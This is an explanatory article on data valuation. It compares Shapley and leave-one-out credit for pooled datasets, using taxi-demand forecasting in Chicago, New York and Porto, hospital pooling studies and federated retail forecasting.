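When companies' data are redundant, a company's Shapley value can be much larger than its leave-one-out value. For example, if five equally good companies have r = 0.5 and the error variance with no data is 2s², the first company lowers the variance to s² and all five lower it to 0.6s², so the pool is worth 1.4s². Each company's Shapley value is a fifth of that, 0.28s². Its leave-one-out value is 0.025s², less than a tenth as much.

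Suppose a ride log scores 0.60 alone, and a concert calendar scores nothing alone but raises the log's accuracy to 0.80. The log's leave-one-out value is 0.80, because the calendar scores nothing without it, and the calendar's is 0.20. These add up to 1.00, although the pool scores only 0.80. If the forecast sells for $100,000, or $1,250 per 0.01 of accuracy, paying the contributors their leave-one-out values would take $125,000. The Shapley values are 0.70 for the log and 0.10 for the calendar, or $87,500 and $12,500.

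*From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) states that a weaker condition, superadditivity, is enough for leave-one-out to give more credit than the Shapley value. Value is superadditive when two groups with no members in common are always worth at least as much together as separately. The claim holds for two contributors but can fail for three. Suppose that each of three companies scores 0 alone, any two score 0.90, and all three score 0.96. This is superadditive, but each company's leave-one-out value is 0.06 and its Shapley value is 0.32, because any two companies complement each other and the third is then nearly redundant.

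The Chicago taxi data are clearly redundant across contributors. In the district where one company carried 49% of the rides, that company had a Shapley value of 20.0 points of accuracy and a leave-one-out value of 1.9. The Shapley values that Azcoitia and colleagues list for the 16 contributors there add up to about 77 points, and the leave-one-out values add up to 3.5.

### Why no dataset has a value of its own

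The same company can be worth much more in one pool than in another. One Chicago company had a Shapley value of 11.2 points in a district where it had 2.5% of the rides, but only 2.0 points in a district where it had 3.4%. The two districts have different rides, so the comparison isn't exact, but volume clearly doesn't explain the difference.

Tamine and colleagues hold the dataset fixed and let the pool around it grow. They add new contributors at random from one population, and assume that accuracy changes smoothly with the mix of records. In a large pool of I contributors, the Shapley value of the fixed dataset is then close to the product of three things:

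- its size, relative to the average dataset in the pool
- a signal that measures how its records differ from everyone else's, counting only differences that affect accuracy
- a factor (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I, which depends only on the number of contributors

The third factor is 0.21 for 16 contributors and 0.05 for 100, so the same log would lose about three quarters of its value as the pool grew from 16 to 100. The approximation is rough for a pool of 16, because the terms it leaves out shrink only slightly faster than the ones it keeps. The signal depends on which other companies are in the pool. A log of night rides has a strong signal if the others drive by day, but almost none if they drive the same streets on the same nights. The signal can also be negative, if the records pull the pooled data away from the pattern that the forecast needs.

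The buyer's purpose can change the answer even when the contributors stay the same. Suppose a market has 80 rides an hour by day and 60 by night, and day and night are equally long. One company predicts the day perfectly and forecasts nothing at night, and another does the reverse. By cosine similarity, the main measure in the taxi study, the day company scores 0.8, the night company 0.6 and the two together 1.0. They count as redundant, with an interaction of −0.4, although their logs share no hours. In this example the two separate scores add up to at least 1 at any level of demand, so cosine similarity can't register the pair as complementary.

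If the buyer instead values the reduction in squared error compared with a forecast of no rides, the day company is worth 80² = 6,400 and the night company 60² = 3,600. Together they are worth 10,000, so the interaction is zero. A third buyer might pay only for a forecast with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. The companies could sell to that buyer only together, so the same two logs would be perfect complements.

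Chen and Waggoner asked whether any pieces of information, apart from trivial cases, are substitutes for every possible decision, and whether someone who already has a set of signals can always design a prediction problem that makes them substitutes. Their answers to both questions were largely negative.

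## When does pooling make the forecast worse?

Overlapping data add little to a forecast, but some data make it less accurate. In the city with day, night and round-the-clock companies, adding B's night rides to C's log lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80, although all the rides in both logs were real. This can happen when the new records come from a company whose hours, districts or customers differ from those the forecast covers.

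### How true records distort a forecast

Azcoitia and colleagues give an example with two companies. One drives round the clock, and its rides follow much the same pattern as the whole market. The other drives only at night. The forecasting model adds up the rides of every company in the coalition, hour by hour, and projects the total's daily and weekly patterns forward. When the night company joins, it adds rides at night but none by day, so the forecast shows a smaller gap between day and night than there is in actual market demand.

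Suppose the market has 80 rides an hour by day and 20 by night, and day and night are equally long. The table shows the rides that different pools would record, and the cosine similarity between each pool's total and the market.

| Companies in the pool | Rides an hour by day | Rides an hour by night | Day-to-night ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock company | 8 | 2 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
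| The same, plus a night company with 3 rides an hour | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| The same, plus a night company with 8 rides an hour | 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus a night company with 3 and a day company with 12 | 20 | 5 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

Accuracy falls further when the night company supplies more rides. Longer logs wouldn't help, because ten years of records from the same two companies would give the same wrong ratio. But adding a day company of the right size would cancel the distortion, much as A's day rides did when A joined B and C.

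### Weighing more data against different data

Bias is systematic error, such as the wrong day-to-night ratio. Variance is the part of the error that comes from chance, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Pooling lowers variance but can add bias, so it helps only if it reduces the error from variance more than it increases the error from bias.

For example, suppose company 1 has 25 days of records, company 2 has 75, and company 1 wants to estimate its average daily demand. Each company's daily demand varies independently around its own average with a variance of 100, and the two averages differ by d rides.

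- If company 1 uses only its own data, its expected squared error is 100/25 = 4.
- If it averages all 100 days, the variance falls to 100/100 = 1. But three quarters of those days come from company 2, so the estimate is off by 0.75d on average. The expected squared error is 1 + (0.75d)², or 1 + 0.5625d².

Pooling therefore helps company 1 only if 0.5625d² is less than 3, which means that d is below about 2.3 rides.

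Company 2 has the same threshold, since its error is 1.33 alone and 1 + 0.0625d² in the pool, which are equal when d is about 2.3. In general, pooling helps both companies if d² is less than the daily variance times (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of days, and otherwise it helps neither. Pooling changes the error more for the company with less data. If d is 4, it raises company 1's error from 4 to 10 and company 2's only from 1.33 to 2.

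*Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) derives errors of this kind for any number of participants. When all participants have the same number of records, they all do best in the full pool if that number is below a threshold, and alone if it is above. The threshold is the variance of the records divided by the variance of the participants' true averages. In one example these variances are 10 and 1, so the threshold is 10 records. Three participants with five records each have an error of 2 alone and 1.3 together. With 25 records each, their error is 0.4 alone and 0.8 together. The participants differ from one another by the same amount in both cases, but with 25 records each has enough data to forecast better alone.

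Company 1 doesn't have to choose between its own data and plain pooling. It can average the two companies' means and give company 2 any weight w. Its expected squared error is then

(1 − w)² × 4 + w² × (1.33 + d²)

which is lowest when w = 4 / (5.33 + d²).

| d | Error with own data | Error with plain pooling | Error with the best weight | Best weight on company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
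| 1 | 4.00 | 1.56 | 1.47 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.25 | 2.29 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 6.06 | 2.88 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 10.00 | 3.25 | 0.19 |

The best weighted average does at least as well as using only company 1's own data (w = 0) or plain pooling (w = 0.75), because company 1 could choose either weight. It helps even when d is too large for plain pooling to work.

Company 1 has to know d, which is hard to estimate. The two companies can compare their recorded averages, but the chance error in that comparison has a variance of 4 + 1.33 = 5.33, which is also the value of d² at which pooling stops helping. Near that threshold, the companies' data can't reliably show whether pooling would help. If company 1 chooses the best weight for d = 1 but the true difference is 4, its error is 7.5, nearly twice the error from using only its own data.

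In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, participants need to know only how much they typically differ from one another. The formula for w still works with the average value of d² in place of the true one, and giving some weight to the others' data then lowers the error on average. But pooling can still worsen the forecast of a company that is unusually different from the rest.

### What happened when hospitals combined their records

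Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tested the same trade-off on a much larger scale in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using records from 12 American hospitals to predict which intensive-care patients would die. They took 1,500 stays per hospital for training and 400 for testing, and trained more than 28,000 models of three types. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

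They first added one hospital's records to another's. With the simplest type of model, adding hospital 443's data raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

The researchers then looked for a way to predict which additions would help. Differences in patients' age, race and sex had no significant relationship with how well a model carried over from one hospital to another. The researchers got a better guide by training a second model to tell the two hospitals' records apart. The more easily it could do so, the worse the forecasting model tended to carry over, though the correlation was modest (−0.30).

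At hospital 199, this measure separated helpful additions from harmful ones:

| Training data for hospital 199 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own records | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture from the available hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

These gaps are small. In most of the hospitals, 5% to 10% of patients died, so a test set of 400 stays contains only about 20 to 40 deaths. With so few deaths, chance could account for a difference of 0.016 at a single hospital. The result also depended on the type of model. At hospital 443, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals.

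Shen and colleagues wanted a good forecast for one hospital. Companies that forecast the whole market have a stronger reason to pool, because each new company makes the training data more like the market. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a comparable situation with four collections of chest X-rays. They trained models to detect a disease using images from one hospital or two, and tested them on images from both. They measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital, and recorded the lowest of the four accuracies.

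Adding the second hospital's data lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings, or 43%. When the researchers cut the combined data to the size of the single hospital's data, the figure rose to 51%. Some of the benefit of adding a second hospital therefore came from having more images.

Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to a shortcut that models learn from pooled data. Pneumonia, for instance, appeared in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. X-rays also carry traces of the hospital's equipment and procedures. A model can use those traces to predict pneumonia more often at the hospital where it is more common, which improves its score without making it any better at detecting the disease. It then does worse on healthy patients there and on sick patients at the other hospital. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, the changes in accuracy followed this pattern.

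Worst-group accuracy is a demanding measure, and it could fall while average accuracy rises. Still, taxi forecasts could have a similar problem: if one company serves mostly the airport and another mostly the centre, pooling their data may improve the forecast for the whole city but worsen it for one district.

### What happened in retail forecasting

Retail studies are closer to the taxi problem because they also forecast demand. Most use federated learning, and its standard form, plain averaging, appears to work better when the participants are more alike.

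*PA-CFL* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) forecasts a single e-commerce company's sales in 14 world regions, treating each region as a separate retailer. Plain averaging gave a worse forecast than stand-alone training in all 14. In West Africa, the root-mean-square error (the typical size of an error, with extra weight on large ones) rose from 18.95 to 59.83.

*Blockchain Federated Learning for Sustainable Retail* (Turazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for weekly sales at 45 Walmart stores. Plain averaging beat stand-alone forecasts and came close to a model trained on all the stores' records in one place. Over-forecasting, which leads grocers to throw food away, fell by more than 5% on average and by more than 40% at some stores whose stand-alone forecasts were poor. The researchers chose plain averaging because the stores' data were so alike. Stores in one chain are probably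 more alike than rival companies would be, so this is a favourable case for pooling.

Between these extremes, *Federated Ensemble Forecasting Under Supply-Chain Market Volatility* (2026) reports errors of 15.9% for local models, 14.8% for plain averaging, and 13.9% for a method that corrects for differences between participants. The local and averaged models were of different types, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

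Pooling can also help on average while harming some participants. In *FedRSPO+* (2026), a study using electricity data, the shared model beat the local one for 18 of the 19 participants that had 60 days of their own data, and did worse for the other. *Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) tested collaboration on sets of images. Even where one collaborative method beat stand-alone training on average, between 8% and 32% of participants did worse with it than they would have alone.

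### Is the data or the method at fault?

Changing the method while keeping the data fixed can show whether the data or the method is making the forecast worse. In the day and night example, the night company's log is accurate, and the forecast gets worse because the two logs are added together as if both companies worked the same hours. An analyst could instead take the day-to-night ratio from the round-the-clock company's log alone, and use both logs to work out which hours of the night are busiest. The same records would then improve the forecast.

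In theory, pooling need not make a forecast worse. Donahue and Kleinberg point out that a participant who can choose the best weight for every other participant never gains by excluding anyone, because it can set any weight to zero. In practice, harm is common because the companies' records may not contain enough information to find the best weights.

In their retail study, Long and colleagues compared plain averaging with stand-alone models but not with a single model trained on all the regions' records. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of the damage came from differences between regions and how much came from averaging the parameters of models that had each been fitted to a different region.

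Sometimes the data and the method together make a forecast worse. Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Who's responsible?*, constructed training data in which one group of records had the wrong labels. A simple method couldn't fit the wrong labels and scored 100% on correct test data, while a more flexible method fitted them and scored 80%. This 20-point loss required both the bad labels and the flexible method. The researchers add the method's designer to the Shapley calculation as an extra player, who then bears only part of the loss.

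### Reweighting, clustering and local adaptation

Reweighting changes how much each record counts. If the companies know what fraction of the market's rides they record in each hour, they can divide their recorded rides by that fraction. In the taxi example, the round-the-clock and night companies together record 8 of the market's 80 rides an hour by day (10%) and 5 of its 20 by night (25%). Dividing 8 by 0.10 and 5 by 0.25 gives the correct totals of 80 and 20. But the companies need an outside source, such as a city regulator, for the market total.

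Compton and colleagues tried a related method, discarding images until each disease was equally common at both hospitals. This often helped. But when adding the second hospital's data had made the model worse, balancing didn't always fix this, and some balanced models did worse than models trained on the full data from one or both hospitals.

Clustering puts similar participants into groups that train separate models. Long and colleagues added random noise to protect privacy, then grouped regions by which variables best predicted their sales. Their automatic rule chose seven clusters. Eight regions in Africa and the Americas formed one cluster, and each had an error about 5% to 38% lower than it had alone. Each of the other six regions was in a cluster of its own and gained nothing. The 69% reduction quoted in the study's abstract is for Eastern Asia in a different setting and isn't typical.

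Whether pooling helped depended on the number of clusters. With two, 12 of the 14 regions shared one cluster, and all 12 had worse forecasts than they had alone. With four, 13 regions had better forecasts than alone, and only Oceania was left out. The automatic rule selected seven because it was based on how compact and well separated the clusters were, not on forecast accuracy. It therefore excluded five regions that could have gained from pooling.

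Forcing different participants into one model creates an error that can persist however large the pool becomes, as Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Personalized Federated Vector Autoregression with Personalization Diversity*. They develop a locally adapted model for participants that record the same variables over time, and apply it to revenue data from many stores. The model combines a shared part, which all participants estimate together, with a part that each fits to its own data. It requires most participants to have the same value for each relationship, such as the effect of last week's sales on this week's. If 60 of 100 stores share a value, the model can treat it as the common one and the other 40 stores as exceptions, but if the stores are split evenly between two values, nothing in the data shows which half is the exception. With enough agreement, the shared part gains accuracy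 from every store's data, while the local part is only about as accurate as each store's own data allow.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined clustering with local adaptation in *Convergence-aware Clustered Federated Graph Learning Framework for Collaborative Inter-company Labor Market Forecasting*. They forecast changes in hiring and departures at 100 companies in each of three industries, and reached more than 97% of the performance of a leading model trained on openly shared data. They used public LinkedIn records in place of the companies' private ones, so the study doesn't test whether companies would be willing to take part.

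### Leaving out harmful data

The pool can also ignore a harmful dataset altogether. Let v\*(S) be the highest v among the subsets of S, including S itself. Replacing v with v\* formalises the assumption by Si and Pei described earlier. If the companies have already trained a model for every coalition, they can find v\* by comparing scores, without further training.

In the worked example, only the entry for B and C changes, from 0.80 to 0.90. The table compares the resulting shares with the original ones.

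| Company | Shapley value with v | Shapley value with v\* | Share of $100,000 with v | Share of $100,000 with v\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.317 | 0.283 | $33,000 | $29,500 |
| B | 0.202 | 0.218 | $21,000 | $22,700 |
| C | 0.442 | 0.458 | $46,000 | $47,700 |

Replacing v with v\* reduces A's credit in the two joining orders in which it comes last. With v, A earns 0.16 in each, partly for undoing the harm from B's rides. With v\*, it earns only 0.06, because the forecast already scores 0.90 when A joins. Averaged over all six orders, these two losses of 0.10 reduce A's credit by 0.033. B and C gain 0.017 each, because B adds 0 instead of −0.10 in the order C, B, A, and C adds 0.50 instead of 0.40 in the order B, C, A.

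A could object that its day rides do correct the distortion from B's night rides, but under v, A gets credit for correcting a distortion that a competent analyst would have avoided. The case for v is stronger if the pool's software can only add up all the logs it receives. Since A has about $3,500 at stake, the companies should decide whether to use v before they see the results.

As a compromise, the extra-player method of Yona and colleagues also gives credit to whoever supplies the step that leaves out harmful data. In this example, that supplier receives 0.008, A 0.292, B 0.210 and C 0.450. The supplier receives little because the step changes the score of only one coalition.

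Adding a company can never lower v\*, because every subset that was available before is still available. No company can therefore have a negative Shapley value under v\*, whereas Azcoitia and colleagues found negative values for some real taxi companies. A company that works only at night may still get a substantial share, because it gets credit in the coalitions where its data improve the forecast.

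But v\* either uses all of the night company's log or drops it, even if the log would be useful for the night hours alone. In the example with 25 and 75 days of records, the same all-or-nothing choice would leave company 1 with an error of 4 whenever d is above 2.3, while the best weighted average would give a smaller error.

Choosing the best subset by its score on the test data also favours subsets that did well by luck. A pool of 16 companies has 65,535 non-empty subsets, and the highest score among so many probably overstates how well that subset will forecast next month. The companies can choose the subset on one period and score it on a later one, but the chosen subset may then do worse than the one it replaced, and negative contributions become possible again.

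## What happened when taxi companies' data were pooled and credited?

Azcoitia and colleagues looked for overlap, complementarity and harm in real taxi logs from Chicago, and calculated how much credit each company would have earned. They released the study as a preprint in 2020 and presented a conference version, *Computing the Relative Value of Spatio-Temporal Data in Data Marketplaces* (2022), in Seattle. Azcoitia's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Human-Centric Data Economy* (2023), includes the full conference paper, with the Chicago figures unchanged and the New York figures revised, and adds a different task, predicting travel times in Porto.

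### How the researchers built the pool

In the first eight months of 2019, 58 taxi companies reported 11.1 million rides to the city. The researchers treated the 15 largest companies as separate contributors and merged the other 43 into a sixteenth, which carried about one ride in twenty. For each coalition, they added up its members' rides over six weeks, forecast the next two weeks from the total, and compared the forecast with the actual rides of all 16 contributors.

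The forecasting model was SARIMA (seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average), a standard statistical method that predicts demand from recent values, recent errors, and the daily and weekly pattern. The measure of accuracy was cosine similarity. If y(t) is the true number of rides in hour t and f(t) is the forecast, then

cosine similarity = Σ y(t)·f(t) / [ √(Σ y(t)²) × √(Σ f(t)²) ]

The sums run over every hour of the test period. The level of the forecast cancels because it scales the numerator and denominator equally.

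A cosine similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an error of 28%, not the 4% that Azcoitia and colleagues take it to mean. This is the root-mean-square error as a share of root-mean-square demand, after scaling the forecast by the best possible constant. It equals √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity. Crude forecasts can also score well. In a market with 80 rides an hour by day and 20 by night, a constant forecast scores 0.86.

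### One forecast for the whole city

Every contributor could forecast the shape of citywide demand alone, with a score above 0.96.

| Forecast | Cosine similarity | Error after the best rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest company | 0.9659 | 26% |
| Median company | 0.9796 | 20% |
| Full pool | 0.9833 | 18% |
| Strongest company | 0.9861 | 17% |

Azcoitia and colleagues conclude that the companies have very little reason to pool their data for a citywide forecast. That conclusion is fair for the median company, whose error would fall only from 20% to 18%. Pooling would cut the weakest company's error by about 30%, though its score would rise by less than two points.

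Three companies scored slightly higher alone (0.9835, 0.9845 and 0.9861) than the full pool did. The researchers tested on a single fortnight, and with margins this small, the pool might have scored higher in a different one.

The citywide scores also imply that the Shapley value would give all 16 contributors nearly equal shares. Each company joins first in one sixteenth of the joining orders, and in those orders it earns its whole stand-alone score. This gives each company between 6.0 and 6.2 points, which add up to 97.8 of the pool's 98.3 points. The companies share the remaining half point for the orders in which they join second or later. The smallest and largest companies would therefore each receive roughly $6,000 from a $100,000 sale. Azcoitia and colleagues also observe that whichever company joins first brings all the value.

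### Forecasts for single districts

A dispatcher needs to know where passengers will be as well as when, so the researchers repeated the exercise for each of Chicago's 77 districts. They set aside 27 where even the full pool scored 0.60 or less. For each of the other 50, which had enough regular demand to forecast, they calculated the gain from pooling as the full pool's score minus the average of the 16 stand-alone scores.

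| Result in the district | Number of districts |
|---|---|
| Full pool scores 0.60 or less | 27 |
| Average gain under 10 points | 17 |
| Average gain of 10 to 20 points | 7 |
| Average gain of at least 20 points | 26 |

Pooling helped most in districts with few rides. The researchers explain that demand is easier to predict in a busy district because it adds up many people's independent decisions. But a busy district could still be hard to forecast. The Near South Side had the fifth-most rides in the city, about 70,000, yet the full pool scored only 0.66 there. The district contains the city's football stadium, a convention centre and several museums, so demand depends on events that a model of daily and weekly patterns can't predict.

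In each of the 50 predictable districts, at least one company could forecast almost as well alone as the full pool could. It wasn't always the same company, or the largest. The average gain of 20 points therefore covers a wide range, from almost nothing for the best company to far more than 20 for others.

The average gain also includes companies that barely work in the district. In district 15, one of the 26 with the largest gains, 10 of the 16 contributors each carried less than 1% of the rides. Their poor stand-alone forecasts raise the average, but a company that picks up a few passengers a week there may have little use for a better forecast.

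### Who earned the credit

Azcoitia and colleagues calculated Shapley values in the 26 districts where pooling gained most. There were only 16 contributors, so they could compute exact values by training a model for every coalition. The figures for district 15 are typical, with large companies getting less credit than their volume suggests and a few small ones getting much more. All values are in points of accuracy, and the last two columns apply them to a hypothetical $100,000 sale.

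| Contributor | Share of rides | Shapley value | Leave-one-out value | Payment by volume | Payment by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 6 | 37.9% | 16.4 | −1.2 | $37,900 | $21,200 |
| Company 14 | 34.0% | 16.7 | −0.9 | $34,000 | $21,500 |
| Company 13 | 18.1% | 17.9 | 0.8 | $18,100 | $23,100 |
| Company 1 | 2.5% | 11.2 | 0.5 | $2,500 | $14,500 |
| Company 12 | 1.9% | 4.4 | −0.1 | $1,900 | $5,700 |
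| The other eleven | 5.6% | 10.9 | −0.4 | $5,600 | $14,100 |

Company 1 would receive almost six times as much under the Shapley value as under a split by volume. It had a Shapley value above 11 in five of the six districts that the preprint lists, so its drivers probably serve a fairly representative mix of passengers. Cosine similarity favours such a company, because a small sample with the right shape scores nearly as well as a large one.

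Companies 6 and 14 carried 72% of the district's rides, yet removing either one slightly improved the forecast. They still earned large Shapley values because they added a great deal to small coalitions. The leave-one-out values are useless for dividing money. Because all 16 add up to −1.3, a proportional split would pay company 6 about $92,000 even though its data made the forecast worse, and charge company 13 about $62,000 even though losing it would hurt the forecast most. Counting negative values as zero would leave the two largest companies with nothing.

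Leave-one-out works no better where one company dominates. In district 17, company 6 carried 56% of the rides, had a leave-one-out value of 8.7 points and would take over 90% of the money. Its Shapley value would give it 45%. Company 14 carried 28% of the rides there, and its leave-one-out value was zero. Across districts, leave-one-out values tracked Shapley values weakly, with an R² of 0.38. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line based on another accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for none.)

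The researchers also report that Shapley values do not correlate well with the number of rides, but their figures for individual districts seem to support only a weaker claim. In the six districts that the preprint lists, a straight line based on each company's share of rides accounts for between 74% and 98% of the variation in Shapley values. Most of that fit comes from two or three big companies, which have both the most rides and the most credit. The pattern is much looser among small companies. The fit may also be worse in the other 20 districts.

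A high R² doesn't justify paying by volume, because a company's share of the credit can rise with its volume without being proportional to it. In district 23, where R² is 0.88, company 1 carried 3.9% of the rides and earned 15.6% of the credit, while company 6 carried 42.9% and earned 29.2%. The evidence is therefore stronger for the researchers' practical conclusion, that splitting by volume overpays large companies at the expense of small ones, than for the claim that volume is a poor guide to value.

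Five of the 96 Shapley values listed for these six districts are negative, and the lowest is −0.6. All five belong to companies that carried at most 1% of the local rides. Company 9's value is negative in two districts but 2.8 in a third, where it also carried only 0.3% of the rides. The negative values are so close to zero that they could easily change sign in another fortnight, so they are weak evidence that a company's data do harm.

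### Would another measure change the shares?

To check that the results did not depend on cosine similarity, Azcoitia and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values in five districts with two other measures. Numerical similarity is based on the average hourly relative gap between forecast and actual demand. Under relative dynamic time warping, a forecast peak can come slightly early or late without counting as an error. The contributors' percentage shares under cosine similarity agreed closely with those under numerical similarity (R² = 0.92) and time warping (R² = 0.87).

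Even when the measures agree closely overall, the choice of measure can greatly change one company's payment. In district 11, company 13 earned 0.06 of the pool's 0.86 under cosine similarity, or 7%, and 0.02 of 0.56 under time warping, or 3.6%. Choosing time warping would roughly halve its payment. Numerical similarity isn't a fully independent check either, because the researchers applied it to rescaled curves, so it also ignores the level of demand.

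### Credit for individual drivers

Azcoitia and colleagues then considered a platform where drivers could sell their own ride records. They estimated Shapley values for 4,968 drivers who worked in Chicago in March and April 2019, using a sample of the orders in which drivers could join the pool because an exact calculation is infeasible with so many contributors. A driver's number of rides predicted their Shapley value poorly (R² = 0.18).

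The thesis adds a better predictor of how well a group of drivers will forecast demand: how closely the group's combined rides follow the shape of total demand (R² = 0.67). This fit is partly to be expected, because the value function also measures how closely the group's forecast follows total demand. Still, comparing two curves is much faster than training a model, so a platform with thousands of drivers could use the comparison to decide whose records to buy.

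For the whole city, seven random drivers reached an average score of 0.95. That score leaves an error of about 31% after the best rescaling, compared with 18% for all the companies together, so the remaining drivers improve the forecast considerably. In medium-sized and small districts, coming within 5% of the best possible score took the records of tens or even hundreds of drivers.

The imagined platform adds drivers in random batches until the forecast is as accurate as the buyer requires. It then searches for the subset of these drivers that gives the most accurate forecast, because some drivers' records only add noise. The platform keeps a fixed percentage of the buyer's payment and passes the rest to the drivers whose data it used. A driver whose records would make the forecast less accurate therefore receives nothing, but doesn't have to pay.

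### New York and Porto

The New York data covered 65 million rides by 33 companies in 261 districts, from April and May 2019. According to Azcoitia's thesis, in 219 of those districts more than three quarters of the companies could forecast demand with a score above 0.9 using only their own data. In 20 of the smallest districts, pooling improved accuracy by at least 10% for more than half of the companies. In four districts with very few rides, even pooling every company's data did not produce accurate forecasts.

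Pooling therefore helped in a much smaller fraction of New York's districts than of Chicago's, probably because the New York data contain almost six times as many rides, from a period a quarter as long. In the New York districts where pooling helped, the number of rides accounted for 17% to 40% of the variation in Shapley values, and 27% on average. This relationship is much weaker than in the six Chicago districts, and is better evidence that ride counts are a poor guide to Shapley values. Leave-one-out values were also a poor guide. But the same team used the same model and measure in both cities, so the New York results test whether the findings hold in another city, not whether they hold with a different method.

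The researchers made bigger changes for Porto. They used 1.71 million trips by 448 taxis, recorded between July 2013 and June 2014, to predict driving times to the airport and to São Bento railway station. They replaced SARIMA with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and measured accuracy by R² instead of cosine similarity.

Some taxis had Shapley values close to twice the average, while others contributed almost nothing or lowered the accuracy. The correlation between a taxi's Shapley value and its number of trips was 0.56 for the airport and 0.39 for the station, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The taxi with the most trips made only a few to either destination. Leave-one-out values were all smaller than 0.01 and unrelated to the Shapley values.

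The researchers suspected that variety mattered more than volume. They measured variety with entropy, which is high when a taxi's trips are spread evenly over many hours, weekdays, months or parts of the city. Entropy correlated with the Shapley value only modestly better than volume did, at 0.62 to 0.69 for the airport and 0.45 to 0.60 for the station.

The Porto test also differs from a real forecast because the researchers split the trips at random into training and test sets, so the model could learn from one trip and predict another from the same afternoon. This is easier than predicting the following week, and could favour taxis that were on the road on unusual days.

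### Choosing whose data to buy

If one company can forecast a district almost as well as the full pool, a buyer may prefer to find that company and pay it alone. The thesis simulates this with the Chicago data. A buyer wants to forecast demand in district 11 and can purchase data from any of the 16 contributors, each at its own price. Before buying, it learns how accurate a forecast from each company's log alone would be. It first buys the log that offers the most accuracy for the price, then keeps buying until the next log seems unlikely to be worth its price.

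When prices were unrelated to value, a buyer who tested records first earned over 90% of the profit available to someone who knew the score of every coalition. A buyer who chose logs by volume did worse than one who picked at random from the logs it could afford. Testing first had a similar advantage with individual drivers. In district 56, a buyer who did so needed five drivers to reconstruct demand, while one who chose the drivers with the most rides needed 49, about as many as a buyer who chose at random.

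This strategy's success suggests that the logs in district 11 are mostly redundant. Stand-alone scores can't show that two weak logs would be strong together, as they might be if one company drives by day and the other by night. If such pairs had mattered much in the district, a buyer relying on stand-alone scores would have missed them and lost more profit.

### Shape without level

Cosine similarity makes sense if the buyer only wants to know which hours will be busy. But to decide where to send taxis, a company has to compare the level of demand in each district.

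A single company's log can give a badly wrong picture of how demand compares between districts. Company 13 carried 18.1% of the rides in district 15 but only 1.3% in district 17, so in its log district 15 would look 14 times as busy, relative to district 17, as it really was. The company could still get a perfect cosine similarity in both districts, because the researchers score each district separately.

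Azcoitia and colleagues suggest correcting the level with the number of taxis, which most cities publish. A company with a tenth of the city's taxis would multiply its rides by ten. This works if its taxis are as busy as everyone else's and spread over the city in the same way, but company 13's clearly aren't. The full pool needs no such correction, since it contains every recorded ride. Cosine similarity therefore understates what the companies would gain from pooling, and it may also give too little credit to large companies, whose logs contain more information about the level.

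### Total demand or a company's own?

Every forecast in the study predicts the rides of all companies together. This suits a city planner, or a scooter firm considering a new area. A taxi company may care more about demand for its own taxis, and its own log already samples those customers. Pooling would give it more data, but from other companies' customers, so a company with strong business of its own might gain less than the study suggests, or even forecast worse.

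The result also depends on the use of one simple model, SARIMA, which forecasts the coalition's total from its own past. It cannot learn that one company's log is a better guide to the night than another's, so adding a company that drives only at night could distort the forecast. Nor does it use the weather, an events calendar or demand in neighbouring districts. A richer model could shrink the gain from pooling by making every company's stand-alone forecast more accurate, or it could find uses for data that SARIMA wastes. Azcoitia and colleagues say they wanted to compare datasets with a reasonable forecasting method, not to build the best one.

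The test period was also short, from 15 to 28 April 2019, and it included Easter. Results in the thesis give a rough idea of how much the dates might matter. In district 11, the full pool scored 0.86 in the Shapley calculation but 0.90 in the buying simulation, which tested forecasts for the second half of March. The two models had slightly different settings, so the dates may not explain the whole gap of about four points. Still, the gap is larger than the Shapley values of half of the 16 contributors in that district, which were three points or less.

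No company took part in the study, and no money changed hands. The researchers assumed that a company would pool its data if its accuracy rose by at least 10 or 20 points, thresholds they chose without asking any companies. They also assumed that a marketplace could train a model on every coalition's data before anyone had agreed to sell. That was easy in Chicago because the city had already published the logs. The law required the companies to report their rides, so none had a reason to alter its log to earn a larger share of the credit.

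## How far can the computed shares be trusted?

The Shapley values for Chicago's taxi companies are exact, but only for the records, forecasting model and accuracy measure that the researchers chose. Other reasonable choices could give different shares. For larger pools, the shares have to be estimated.

### Too many coalitions to train

Lin and colleagues express the computing time of a Shapley calculation as the number of coalitions multiplied by the time it takes to score one. A pool of n companies has 2ⁿ coalitions, so each extra company doubles the work. If training a model for each coalition takes one second, a pool of 16 companies, which has 65,536 coalitions, takes about 18 hours, and a pool of 30 takes about 34 years. For Chicago's 4,968 drivers, the number of coalitions has about 1,500 digits.

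The usual shortcut is to sample the orders in which companies could join the pool. A computer draws an order at random, adds the companies one at a time, trains a model after each addition, and credits each company with the resulting change in accuracy. It then averages each company's credits over many orders. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

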